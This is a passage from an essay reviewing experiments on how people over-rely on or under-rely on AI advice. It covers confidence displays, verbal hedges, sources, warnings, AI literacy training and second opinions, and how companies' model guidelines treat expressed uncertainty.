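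These results fit the earlier formula for when checking is worthwhile. A highlighted route lowers k, the effort of checking, and a larger payment raises L, the loss from following a wrong answer. The studies focused on wrong advice, so they are weaker evidence about right advice, although a route that reaches the exit should reassure people as readily as one that goes through a wall alarms them.

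Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer, and that most explanations don't allow this. An accurate account of how a model reached its answer may still leave the user unable to tell whether the answer is right.

Fok and Weld's argument explains why highlighted routes helped in mazes and why highlighted words helped the hotel-review judges so little in Schemmer and colleagues' study. But in the pricing experiments, the visible coefficients gave people what they needed to notice an absurd charge for extra bathrooms, and those people corrected the model less than people who didn't see the coefficients. Being able to check an explanation is therefore best read as necessary but not sufficient, since people also have to notice that they can check it and think it worth the effort.

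The argument also becomes circular if researchers wait to see whether an explanation helped before deciding whether it was verifiable, because then no result could count against it. The maze studies avoid this because anyone can see in advance that tracing a route is easier than finding one. It is much harder to tell in advance whether an explanation of a medical answer is verifiable. For example, a chatbot that tells a cancer patient to avoid fat might add that fat is hard to digest when the pancreas works poorly. That sounds like a reason, but the patient would need medical knowledge to see that it doesn't justify the advice.

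### Confidence scores and ranges

A confidence score doesn't explain an answer, but it could help people decide which answers to check. This works only if low scores go mostly to wrong answers and people act on those scores.

McGrath, Mehta and colleagues (2020), in *When Does Uncertainty Matter?*, tested how people respond to a model's uncertainty about rents in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Their 190 participants estimated the monthly rent of seven apartments, saw a model's prediction for each, and revised their estimates. One group saw only the prediction. Four other groups also saw a curve showing which rents were likely, which was narrow, wide, lopsided or double-humped depending on the group. The double-humped curve meant that the rent was probably well above or well below the prediction.

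People who saw any curve ended up an average of $49 closer to the model's prediction than people who saw none, even though a wide or double-humped curve is a reason to give the prediction less weight. Participants with a strong background in machine learning moved furthest towards the prediction when the curve was narrow, as they should have, but there were only 8 to 15 of them for each display. Other participants showed no clear pattern. Seeing the uncertainty plotted may have made the model seem more competent to them.

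The trial measured agreement with the model rather than accuracy, because the apartments were hypothetical and the researchers treated the model's predictions as the true rents when they awarded bonuses. The $49 result also warrants some caution, because the five groups did not differ significantly in how far they moved from their first estimates.

In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, Cao, Liu and Huang (2024) used real images and a classifier's real errors. Fifty people without medical training looked at 15 photographs of skin lesions, three of which were melanomas. They judged each lesion to be benign or cancerous, saw the classifier's verdict, and judged it again. The classifier was right about 12 of the 15.

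One group saw only the verdict. A second saw the classifier's raw confidence as a percentage, and a third saw a calibrated percentage, adjusted so that verdicts with a score of 80% should be right about 80% of the time. The fourth group saw the calibrated score as a frequency. For example, the screen might show that the AI would classify 72 of 100 similar cases as benign, and that 51 of those 72 would really be benign.

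None of the scores detectably helped people resist wrong verdicts. Participants who had first answered correctly switched to the classifier's wrong verdict in 44% of cases without a score, 50% with the raw percentage, 61% with the calibrated percentage and 57% with the frequency. These differences were not statistically significant, but each group had only 18 to 24 such cases, so the trial could have missed a fairly large effect in either direction.

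Participants who saw the confidence score as a frequency were more likely to switch their answers when the classifier was more confident, while percentages had no such effect. But a confidence score is a good guide only if the classifier isn't confident in its worst mistakes. This classifier called one melanoma benign with a raw confidence of 94%, so the 86% of participants who had correctly judged it to be cancer would have switched to a wrong answer if they had followed the score.

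In a rough comparison based on the published totals for all four groups, participants switched in about half of the 289 disagreements in which the classifier was right and in 46 of the 86 in which it was wrong. They barely distinguished right verdicts from wrong ones, and their accuracy rose from 53% to 67% mainly because the classifier was right much more often than they were.

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues studied misleading confidence labels in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered first, then saw scripted advice that was right half the time and carried a label of high, medium or low confidence. The label was helpful on eight puzzles (high confidence in right advice or low confidence in wrong advice), misleading on seven, and "medium" on five.

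Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with helpful labels and by only 2 points on those with misleading labels. Fregosi and colleagues also calculated two odds ratios:

- When the advice was right and the participant had been wrong, they compared keeping the wrong answer with switching to the right one. The ratio was 0.53 under a high-confidence label, so most people switched, and 5.96 under a low-confidence label, so most people refused good advice.
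- When the advice was wrong and the participant had been right, they compared giving in with holding out. The ratio was 0.46 under a high-confidence label and 0.14 under a low-confidence one. Most people held out either way, but more of them gave in to confident advice.

A low-confidence label therefore led people to reject some wrong advice, but also a great deal of right advice. The labels were unreliable, since only 8 of the 15 high and low labels correctly indicated whether the advice was right. Nobody told the participants this, and they followed the labels. They also rated high-confidence advice as more useful than low-confidence advice.

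The study did not randomize the labels. Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same labels, and there was no group without labels, so some of the 18-point gap may come from differences between the puzzles. The results for wrong advice suggest that it does, because people resisted it best under the medium label, with a ratio of 0.07, when the low label should have made them most suspicious.

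### Telling people how accurate an adviser is

Stating an adviser's overall accuracy can help people decide how often to follow it, but doesn't let them identify which answers are wrong.

*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) tested such statements on 545 people. Participants read transcripts from *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s American television show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and two were lying. They guessed who was telling the truth in five transcripts, then saw GPT-4's guesses and could keep their own or switch. The researchers chose the transcripts so that GPT-4 was right in one, two or three of the five. They told half of the participants how many GPT-4 had got right, but not which ones.

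| GPT-4's accuracy | Participants told? | Transcripts on which they switched | Change from first guesses | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 22% | −5 points | 26% |
| 20% | Yes | 14% | +0.4 points | 25% |
| 40% | No | 24% | −2 points | 38% |
| 40% | Yes | 17% | +2 points | 44% |
| 60% | No | 25% | about +10 points | 48% |
| 60% | Yes | 23% | about +10 points | 46% |

Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude that disclosure prevented the weak adviser from harming people's performance. People who didn't know how weak it was lost 5 points by listening to it, while people who knew lost nothing. But both groups ended up about equally accurate, because the informed group had made worse first guesses (about 25% right, compared with 31%). They made those guesses before learning anything about the AI, so disclosure can't have caused the difference. A safer conclusion is that disclosure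 made people switch less often. With the 40% adviser, the informed group also had significantly higher final accuracy, although it had started about two points ahead.

Disclosing accuracy seems to work by correcting people's expectations. Without this information, participants expected GPT-4 to be right about 60% of the time, whichever version they had. That was too high for the two weaker versions and about right for the best one, and disclosure reduced the influence of only the weaker two.

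Participants who knew that the adviser was right only 20% of the time still switched to its guess on 14% of transcripts. A random guess among three contestants is right 33% of the time, so the adviser's guess was evidence against the contestant it named.

Showing people an AI's accuracy can also make them rely on it more. Cao and colleagues cite an earlier deception experiment in which this happened even when the stated accuracy was 50% on a choice between two options. Some people may take any official-looking number as a recommendation.

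### Hedges in the answer itself

A chatbot can express doubt in ordinary words about some answers and not others. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested whether this helps people with medical questions. Their 404 participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions and could use any source they liked. One group worked without AI, and the other three saw answers attributed to a fictional AI search engine. The researchers had taken these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, and half of them were wrong.

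One of these groups saw answers without hedges. For another, half the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems...". For the last group, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems...". The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than plain ones.

The table gives the percentage of questions that participants answered correctly, as estimated by Kim and colleagues' statistical models.

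| Group and type of answer | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI without hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, plain answer | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, hedged answer | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, plain answer | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, hedged answer | 83.1% | 48.0% |

Over all eight questions, people in the first-person group were right 72.8% of the time, compared with 63.9% for those who never saw a hedge. The impersonal group reached 67.9%, which was not a significant improvement. The two hedged groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, so the trial is only weak evidence that the first-person wording works better than the impersonal one. The researchers also had not planned in advance to separate right answers from wrong ones, so that analysis was exploratory.

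The random hedges probably helped by prompting people to check other sources. Half of the hedged answers and half of the plain ones were wrong, so participants could not have gained simply by rejecting the hedged answers and accepting the rest. In the first-person group, participants reported doing their own internet search for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of plain ones. Some said that the system's uncertainty had prompted them to search or to open its links.

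The hedges may also have made people warier of the whole system. When the AI was wrong and didn't hedge, the first-person group answered correctly 43.6% of the time, about 11 percentage points more often than people who never saw a hedge. Applying the earlier signal detection formula to these rates gives a d′ of about 0.8 for people who never saw hedges and about 1.3 for the first-person group, whether or not the AI hedged. These figures are rough and partly reflect what people knew or looked up themselves, but they suggest that the first-person group was better at telling right answers from wrong ones and not just more cautious.

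Within each group, however, hedges had a cost. A first-person hedge lowered accuracy by 3.0 points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong. If p is the share of hedged answers that are wrong, the hedge improves accuracy overall when

8.4 × p > 3.0 × (1 − p)

which requires p to be above about 26%. For an impersonal hedge, with a cost of 11.7 points and a benefit of 15.2, the figure is about 43%. In the trial, half of the hedged answers were wrong, so both kinds helped. If only one hedged answer in 20 were wrong, a first-person hedge would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer did about seven times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That may well be true of advice about medicines but not of a film recommendation.

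The calculation treats uncertain estimates as exact and leaves out any effect on the plain answers, but it still shows why a system should hedge only doubtful answers. Hedging everything would discourage people from using many right answers and could discourage them from using the system at all. People in the first-person group said they were less willing to use it in future, even though they had made better decisions with it.

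### Sources and contradictions

If hedges help by prompting people to look for evidence, supplying the evidence with the answer should help more. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), a later trial by Kim and a partly different team, tested this with 308 participants, who answered difficult factual questions after reading a language model's answers. The researchers varied whether the model's answer was correct, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with sources.

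Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, as in Bansal and colleagues' experiments. Sources and contradictions within the explanation each made people rely less on wrong answers. An explanation contradicts itself when, for example, the answer is "yes" but the facts given to support it imply "no".

This fits Fok and Weld's argument. An explanation that reads smoothly gives a lay user nothing to test, but a source lets her compare the answer with something else. If two statements contradict each other, she can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing anything about the subject.

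Contradictions are an unreliable safeguard, though, because a wrong answer can come with a consistent explanation, as the advice to replace table salt with bromide could have done. A muddled explanation can also discourage people from accepting a right answer. If developers make explanations more coherent without making the answers more accurate, they will remove one of the few warning signs that lay users can recognise.

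Sources have a different weakness in that many people don't open them. In the 2024 trial, participants clicked at least one link for about a third of the questions, but for about two thirds they said they had based their answer on reading the linked sources. Some may have counted reading the list of links as reading the sources. One participant explained that if a link's title agreed with the AI's answer, "I assumed it was the right answer". Titles that match a wrong answer might therefore make it more convincing. The 2025 result still suggests that, on balance, sources reduce over-reliance, at least when people are answering questions for a study and have time to look.

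### Disclaimers, highlighting and missing conclusions

Some displays are meant to make people think harder without giving them new evidence. Bo and colleagues tested three such displays in their GPT-4o trial, which used law school admission questions and jars of beans. Participants saw right and wrong advice equally often.

One group saw the same disclaimer after every answer, a request to verify the information because the model might not know the full context. A second saw uncertain words highlighted in red or pink. A third saw advice that included an argument for an answer but not the answer itself. People in this group had to match the argument to one of five options on the law questions and do the last step of the calculation themselves on the jars.

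The table shows the results for the law questions, leaving out cases in which a person's first answer already matched the advice.

| Display | Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | Ratio of following right to following wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 44% | 1.17 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 1.62 |
| Highlighting | 52% | 62% | 1.35 |
| Unstated answer | 58% | 63% | 1.54 |

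Highlighting and leaving the answer unstated both led people to reject wrong advice significantly more often. People also followed right advice less often, by 14 percentage points with highlighting and 8 with the answer unstated. Neither drop was statistically significant, but both are too large to assume they were due to chance.

The disclaimer was the only display that significantly improved the ratio. It was also the only one with which people gained less confidence after following wrong advice than after following right advice. These results are puzzling because the disclaimer was the same on every answer, and Skitka's "Verify" prompt, which also appeared beside every directive, had no effect. Perhaps the disclaimer made people read the argument a little more critically, although they spent hardly any more time on it than people who saw plain advice.

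The result may also be due to chance. The law task had only two questions. Bo and colleagues compared the ratio for each of three displays, once on the law questions and at three different cut-offs on the jars for what counts as relying on advice. Only one of these 12 overlapping comparisons was significant (p = 0.04), and none of the displays significantly improved the ratio for the jars.

A more basic problem was that the highlighting measured how predictable the wording was, not how likely the claim was to be true. It marked words to which GPT-4o had given a low probability, in red below about 37% and in pink from there to about 61%. A model can express a correct point in unusual words, or make a common error in very predictable ones. The researchers told participants that the colours showed uncertainty, but not how they had measured it. The highlighting made people less confident, and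 those who saw it rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful.

In the jar task, leaving out the final figure mainly made people ignore the advice more often. If any move towards the advice counts as following it, people who had to finish the calculation followed 67% of helpful advice, down from 91% with plain advice, and resisted 43% of unhelpful advice, up from 15%. Because they relied less on both kinds, the ratio of helpful to unhelpful advice followed, as rates, rose only from 1.07 to 1.18. They also took nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they had spent on their first estimate.

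Friction may have done so little here, while random hedges helped in the medical trial, because Bo and colleagues asked their participants not to consult outside sources, whereas Kim and colleagues let theirs search the internet. Someone who doubts a medical answer can look it up, but someone who doubts an estimate of jellybeans can only look at the picture again. The trials also differ in many other ways. A simple experiment could test this explanation by showing all participants the same hedges and letting only some of them use a search engine, but nobody has run it yet.

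### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Both companies have published rules for how their models should express uncertainty. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, in its 2025 editions, asks its models to communicate uncertainty whenever this would or should affect what the user does, and to take extra care when a wrong answer could have serious consequences. By default, the models should use ordinary language instead of percentages. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model to acknowledge when it doesn't know something and to avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has.

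The constitution accepts the kinds of reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, such as asking for code without wanting to learn how to write it. It compares trust in AI to trust in a good doctor or an encyclopedia, which people reasonably consult without verifying everything. On this view, such trust is appropriate if the source is reliable and people's trust responds to how reliable it is. The second condition is very close to appropriate reliance, but it describes how users behave, which a model can influence only through what it writes.

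The trials give reasonable support to OpenAI's preference for words. First-person hedges improved people's decisions, while percentages did not detectably help Cao and colleagues' participants. But the trials used different tasks and systems, and the frequency format did change how people responded to the classifier's confidence. None of the trials described here compared a hedge in words with a percentage on the same answers.

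The case for matching expressed confidence to accuracy is stronger. Hedges on correct answers made people less accurate in the medical trial, and misleading labels were associated with poor decisions in Fregosi and colleagues' study. But Kim and colleagues cite research from 2022 and 2023 in which language models' expressed confidence matched their accuracy poorly. Those models are long out of date, so the finding may not hold for current ones, but it shows that a model can sound suitably modest while hedging on correct answers.

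The first edition of OpenAI's rules, from May 2024, ranked possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. The results of the medical trial, which the researchers ran in September 2023, followed the same order. In the two groups that saw hedges, people were correct 92% to 95% of the time after unhedged right answers, 83% to 89% after hedged right answers, 48% to 52% after hedged wrong answers, and 33% to 44% after unhedged wrong answers. People without AI scored between the hedged right and hedged wrong results, with 78% correct on the questions the AI got right and 65% on those it got wrong.

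The comparison is inexact because working without an AI differs from asking one and getting no answer, but it supports the idea that a model should sometimes decline to guess. Hedging a wrong answer is better than stating it confidently, yet about half of the people in the trial who read a hedged wrong answer still gave it as their own.

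## Randomized trials of warnings, training and answering first

Designers and teachers can make users answer before they see a recommendation, warn them about mistakes, or train them to judge the system's output. Unlike adding a hedge or a source link, these measures don't change how the recommendation is presented. They are cheap and would suit almost any recommender. The risk is that users become more cautious without getting better at judging, and then reject right answers along with wrong ones.

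### Making people think before they accept

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos ran the best-known test of cognitive forcing in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Their 199 participants made nutrition decisions about meals, with suggestions from a simulated AI. In one design, people decided first and could revise their choice after seeing the suggestion. The other two designs showed the suggestion only on request or after a wait.

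With these cognitive forcing designs, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions than when the AI's suggestion and explanation simply appeared. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and a company that makes its users wait may lose them to one that doesn't. The gains were larger for people with a high "need for cognition", the psychologists' term for enjoying mental effort, so cognitive forcing probably helps least with people who are least inclined to check.

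Buçinca and colleagues reported their main result for the three designs combined, so it doesn't show how well each one works. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues tested two of the ideas separately in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (2026). Their participants, who were not recruited as experts, judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same man. The advice came from a real face-recognition model that judged 92.5% of the pairs correctly.

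In the first experiment, 80 people saw the advice immediately for half of the pairs and only on request for the other half, where they requested it for 26.5% of the pairs. They followed advice they had requested more often than advice that appeared automatically, apparently because they asked when they were unsure. When they didn't ask, they avoided more of the model's mistakes but made more of their own. Overall accuracy was about the same whether the advice appeared automatically or on request.

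In the second experiment, everyone saw the advice and could ask for a score showing how similar the two faces were. People asked for it on 12% of the pairs the model judged correctly and 20% of those it got wrong, so their doubts were somewhat better than random at picking out its mistakes. The score did little to settle those doubts, as people who asked for it tended to reject the advice, and they did significantly worse when the advice was right.

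### Advice only after a disagreement

The last face-matching experiment used a stricter form of answering first. Its 86 participants judged some pairs with the advice in view from the start. For other pairs, they answered alone and saw the advice only if it contradicted their answer, which they could then change. The table gives the number of wrong final answers in each condition, calculated from the published percentages.

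| When people saw the advice | Wrong answers when the model was right (3,182 cases) | Wrong answers when the model was wrong (258 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | 192 (6%) | 73 (28%) |
| Only after a disagreement | 138 (4%) | 97 (38%) |

Kokje and colleagues report over-reliance in 0.9% of all cases when people saw advice only after disagreeing with the model, compared with 2.1% when they saw it from the start. The lower figure covers only the 31 cases in which someone gave up a right answer after seeing wrong advice. In another 66 cases, the participant made the same mistake as the model, so no advice appeared and the researchers did not count the case as over-reliance. They did count shared mistakes when the advice was visible from the start. When shared mistakes are counted in both conditions, delayed advice led to more wrong answers on the pairs the model got wrong and fewer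 on the pairs it got right.

This differs from the usual summary of the study, that delaying advice reduces over-reliance but increases under-reliance. That summary fits the first two experiments better, although neither showed a significant improvement when the model was wrong. In the disagreement experiment, the delay avoided 54 errors on pairs the model got right and added 24 on pairs it got wrong. The difference in overall accuracy was not significant. Taken at face value, though, these figures imply that advice from the start would be better if accepting one of the model's mistakes did more than about 2.3 times as much harm as rejecting a right answer, as it easily could at a border.

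Participants judged the advice well when they disagreed with the model. They switched to right advice in 59% of cases and kept their own right answer against wrong advice in 84%. These are the two rates used by Schemmer and colleagues, and they add up to 1.43, far above the 1 that a coin toss would give. Participants could check the advice by looking at the faces again. The weakness of the design is that they had no reason to look again when they and the model agreed on a wrong answer. The researchers had told them that advice would appear only after a disagreement, so seeing no advice effectively confirmed their answer.

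Answering first is therefore most useful when the person's own mistakes differ from the recommender's. That may be why estimating each apartment's price first seemed to protect people in the pricing experiments, but answering first would not protect the cancer patient who already believes fat is harmful.

### Warnings that worked and warnings that didn't

Warnings are easier to add than delays, and nearly every chatbot has one. The most encouraging results come from Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*. In three experiments, people classified pictures of invented tissue samples by whether most cells were dark or light. A simulated AI labelled each sample and got 10 out of 60 wrong, all of them samples with the same 40/60 split between the two colours. People then classified more samples without the AI.

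In the first experiment, the researchers told some of the 175 students that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told others that 80% were correct, and gave the rest no figure. The other two experiments, with 198 and 243 online participants, used a general warning that AI systems can make mistakes and can be biased. The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of sample the AI got wrong.

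| Experiment | What people learned about the AI | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing about its accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | No warning | about 30% | about 28% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | about 14% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | General warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

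The last column shows that people can learn a recommender's mistake and repeat it without the recommender. Someone who has followed a chatbot's bad advice for a month may go on making the same mistakes without the chatbot.

The warnings do not seem to have increased under-reliance. People made few errors on the other samples, whether or not they had read a warning. A good warning should have this result, but the task made it easy to achieve because anyone who looked at the picture could usually see the right answer.

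The third experiment weakens the case considerably. It used the same general warning as the second, but people who had read it followed the AI's mistakes almost as often as people who hadn't. Vicente and Matute argue that the warning still protected people afterwards, because the warned group's errors no longer differed significantly from those of people who had never used the AI, while the unwarned group's did. But the difference between the warned and unwarned groups was not significant either. The drop from 24% to 15% is consistent with the earlier results and may be real, but this experiment doesn't establish it.

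The first experiment also leaves some doubt about whether the wording mattered. People who read "20% wrong" made fewer errors than those who read "80% correct", but the difference was not significant, and the "20% wrong" group differed reliably from the uninformed group only in the second half of the trials with the AI. The uninformed group estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, which was closer to the true 17% than either informed group's estimate. They knew roughly how often the AI was wrong but still followed it, much as Skitka's students did.

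Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested a notice like the one under a real chatbot's answers. They gave 186 medical students three cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one, the students received feedback attributed to ChatGPT that supported the other. They changed their diagnosis 15.3% of the time without the notice and 15.9% of the time with it.

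The paper's title is stronger than the trial can support. Kıyak and colleagues had written the cases to be ambiguous, with signs of both diagnoses, so the advice contained no clear mistake for students to catch. The students also gave the advice little weight from the start (0.15, compared with an average of 0.30 in earlier advice research), so there was little reliance for a warning to reduce. The data are compatible with anything from the notice halving the odds of a switch to more than doubling them. The trial shows that a notice may do nothing for people who already doubt the adviser, but it didn't test whether one would protect a trusting patient from a plainly wrong answer.

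Peters and Scharlau instructed some of their participants to be sceptical of an AI's advice. All participants read that the AI was good at judging the shapes or pictures but could make errors. The sceptical group also read that human intuition is a useful guide to such errors, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. The AI's accuracy began at about 90%, fell in steps to 45%, and then recovered.

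The instruction didn't help. Advice raised sensitivity (d′) by 0.85 in the sceptical group and 0.89 in the other, and the ranges of uncertainty overlap. This overall difference is tiny, though Peters and Scharlau describe it as worse performance. Sceptical participants gained slightly but reliably less from right advice, by 0.13. Wrong advice also hurt them about 0.07 less, but that difference could easily be chance. The instruction barely changed what people did, as both groups accepted a little over three quarters of all the advice.

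### What separates the successes from the failures

Timing doesn't explain why some warnings worked and others didn't. Vicente and Matute warned participants before the task in both their second and third experiments, but the results while the AI was on differed. Peters and Scharlau also warned participants beforehand, without success. Repeating a notice hasn't reliably helped either. The disclaimer that Bo and colleagues showed with every answer improved discrimination on the law questions but not on the jars.

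*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review by Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin of how people deal with plausible but false chatbot answers, offers a more useful way to compare the trials. It separates scepticism (recognising that an answer may be wrong), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance (whether the answer affects the decision). It also distinguishes trying to verify an answer from finding the error. A person can doubt an answer and still use it, or check it and miss the mistake.

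A warning acts on scepticism, but a large mistake does its harm through reliance. For people who reject only what they have found to be wrong,

share of wrong answers caught = share doubted × share of those checked × share of checks that find the error

Suppose a warning raises the share of wrong answers that people doubt from 20% to 50%, and people check half of the answers they doubt. If nine checks in ten find the error, the share of wrong answers caught rises from 9% to 22.5%. If only one check in ten finds it, the share rises from 1% to 2.5%, and an experimenter would probably conclude that the warning had failed. People who can't check may instead reject every answer they doubt, which catches more wrong answers but also rejects more right ones.

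This fits most of the results. In the tissue task, a second look at the picture was nearly always enough to find the error. The medical students had nothing to check, because their cases had been written with no clear answer. Peters and Scharlau's participants could look at the shapes again, but many weren't good at judging them, and the instruction gave them no new way to check. The exception is Vicente and Matute's third experiment, where checking was as easy as before but the warning still made almost no difference while the AI was on.

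All 18 studies in Blanchard and colleagues' table examine reliance, but only six examine verification and two examine scepticism. When a warning fails, it is therefore usually unclear whether people ignored it, doubted the answer without checking, or checked and found nothing. In one trial in the review, discrediting AI as a source made people more sceptical of it in general but didn't reduce the influence of particular false claims.

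Specific warnings look more promising. General notices don't tell people which answers to doubt, and Blanchard and colleagues conclude that these notices have the weakest and most mixed effects. They point to a 2023 study by Cabrera and colleagues in which descriptions of where an AI tends to fail helped people detect its errors in three tasks. In Vicente and Matute's experiment, all the AI's mistakes were on one kind of sample, but none of the warnings mentioned this. The experiment would be worth repeating with a warning that did.

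To warn users about specific subjects, someone has to know where the system fails, which is harder to establish for a chatbot than for a pricing model. Developers can list risky subjects, such as doses and citations, but only as a rough guide. According to Blanchard and colleagues, no study in their review compared risky subjects with safer ones, so there is no direct evidence that naming a subject makes people check it more.

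### Teaching people about AI

Training should help more than a warning because it can also teach people how to check. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested a very short training text on 36 final-year pupils in Estonia. Nineteen read about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it well, with screenshots of mistakes, while the other 17 read only a general introduction. In October 2024, all 36 solved eight mathematical puzzles with answers from GPT-4o, half of which were wrong.

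Pupils who read the full text accepted 48.7% of the wrong answers, compared with 55.9% among untrained pupils, a difference that could easily be chance. They also rejected 36.8% of the right answers, compared with 19.1%, a significant difference. If anything, the trained pupils were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. They followed right answers about 14.5 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with about 25 points for the untrained pupils.

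The teaching consisted only of a short text, which pupils read for an average of 4.3 minutes. Those who read it felt better informed than the others about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not significantly better informed about its limitations, which was the part they needed. Puppart and Aru also excluded five pupils who had skimmed the full text in under 30 seconds. This should have made the training look better, yet the trial still found no benefit. With so few pupils, though, it could have missed a moderate one.

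Across both groups, pupils rejected a wrong answer from ChatGPT 69 times, but then found the right answer themselves only 22 times. The puzzles were hard for them, and recognising that a solution was wrong didn't give them a better one. Pupils who took longer over their decisions accepted fewer wrong answers but also rejected more right ones. This is a correlation, but cognitive forcing can produce the same trade-off.

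Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, had better results with a two-hour workshop at a French school. Pupils aged 13 to 15 learned why chatbots give wrong or incomplete answers, then practised in groups by predicting whether a question would get a satisfactory answer, putting it to a chatbot, judging the reply, and revising the question if necessary. Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who had not attended worked on six science problems with a chatbot, usually GPT-4o mini. Each problem came with a suggested question to type in. The researchers had left important details out of half of these questions without telling the pupils, and the incomplete questions tended to produce poor answers.

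| What pupils did | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Used a well-specified question | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Used a question with details missing | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Asked a follow-up after using a question with details missing | 59.2% | 27.9% |

The pupils who attended also judged the answers more accurately and got slightly better final marks. They rejected more of the bad questions without rejecting significantly more of the good ones, but the test of whether they had become more selective was inconclusive. The large difference was in follow-up questions. These pupils had learned a way to respond when an answer looked inadequate, whereas the Estonian pupils could only accept or reject an answer.

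The study is weaker evidence than a randomized trial because the researchers assigned whole classes according to the timetable. They also left out 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test, and who may have been less keen than the rest. Asking a chatbot to fill in missing details is easier than catching a falsehood stated confidently, and Clerc and colleagues did not set out to teach pupils to verify facts with outside sources. I expect the workshop to help more with vague answers than with specific, wrong ones like the bromide answer.

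Short training has also reduced over-reliance, so length and practice alone don't seem to explain the contrast between four minutes of reading and two hours of practice. Puppart and Aru cite two earlier trials in which a short text reduced over-reliance. One of those texts, tested by Chiang and Yin in 2021, warned people that a model does worse on data unlike its training data, which indicated where to be careful. In Skitka's flight task, a brief lesson on automation errors reduced commission errors by about a third.

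### Practice at finding the AI's mistakes

Practical exercises can also fail. In *To Err Is AI!* (2024), He, Bharos and Gadiraju tested a debugging exercise with 234 people. It was meant to help people judge when to rely on an AI by having them examine its performance critically, as a programmer looks for faults in a program. Instead, participants relied on the AI less after the exercise, and no more appropriately. The researchers suspect that seeing the AI's weaknesses so early discouraged people from relying on it.

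The engineering students in Manzey's study also saw their aid fail early but kept using it, perhaps because they could check each diagnosis. Debugging may work better when the faults follow a pattern that people can recognise later, or when people practise the same check they will use afterwards.

Expertise and longer training don't remove the problem either. Qazi and colleagues gave diagnostic cases to 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 2026). Half could consult correct advice from ChatGPT. The other half could consult advice in which the researchers had inserted errors on three of the six cases. The physicians with correct advice averaged 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed advice averaged 73.3%.

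All of the physicians had received the training, so the trial can't show whether it helped; untrained physicians might have done much worse. It does show that medical knowledge and 20 hours of instruction together weren't enough to neutralise the errors, even though physicians are far better equipped than patients to find them. The trial gives no measure of how often these physicians rejected good advice, which matters for judging any training that makes them more careful.

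### Second opinions

A second adviser could give people a way to check an answer when they lack one. Lu, Wang and Yin tested this in three randomized experiments (*Does More Advice Help?*, 2024). When a second opinion always appeared beside the AI's recommendation, people relied less on wrong recommendations but also less on right ones. It made no difference whether the opinion came from another person or another AI model. When people could choose when to ask for another person's opinion, asking sometimes reduced over-reliance without increasing under-reliance.

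A small calculation shows why a second opinion has this drawback. Suppose a recommender answers yes-or-no questions and is right 90% of the time, a second adviser is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. In 100 questions, they will disagree on 26, on average. Someone who drops the recommendation at every disagreement will avoid 8 wrong answers but lose 18 right ones, so she would do better without the second adviser.

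The second adviser is very useful if the user treats its disagreement with the recommender as a reason to look further. She then checks only 26 of the 100 answers, and those include 8 of the recommender's 10 errors.

A second opinion helps users catch a recommender's mistakes only to the extent that the two advisers' errors are independent. If the second adviser makes all the same mistakes as the first, it will confirm every one of them. Two chatbots trained on much the same text could easily share a popular error. A pharmacist, or a page that neither chatbot drew on, is therefore a better second opinion, even if the pharmacist is less accurate overall.

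People who can choose when to ask will ask when they feel unsure, as Kokje and colleagues' participants seem to have done, so they won't ask when a mistake is convincing.

### Assistants that adapt to the user's trust

Most of these measures treat all users alike, although a warning that helps a trusting user may only discourage a sceptical one. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) tested an assistant that adapts to the user's level of trust. When trust is low, it adds an explanation supporting its answer, to make the user consider the answer more carefully. When trust is high, it explains why the answer might be wrong.

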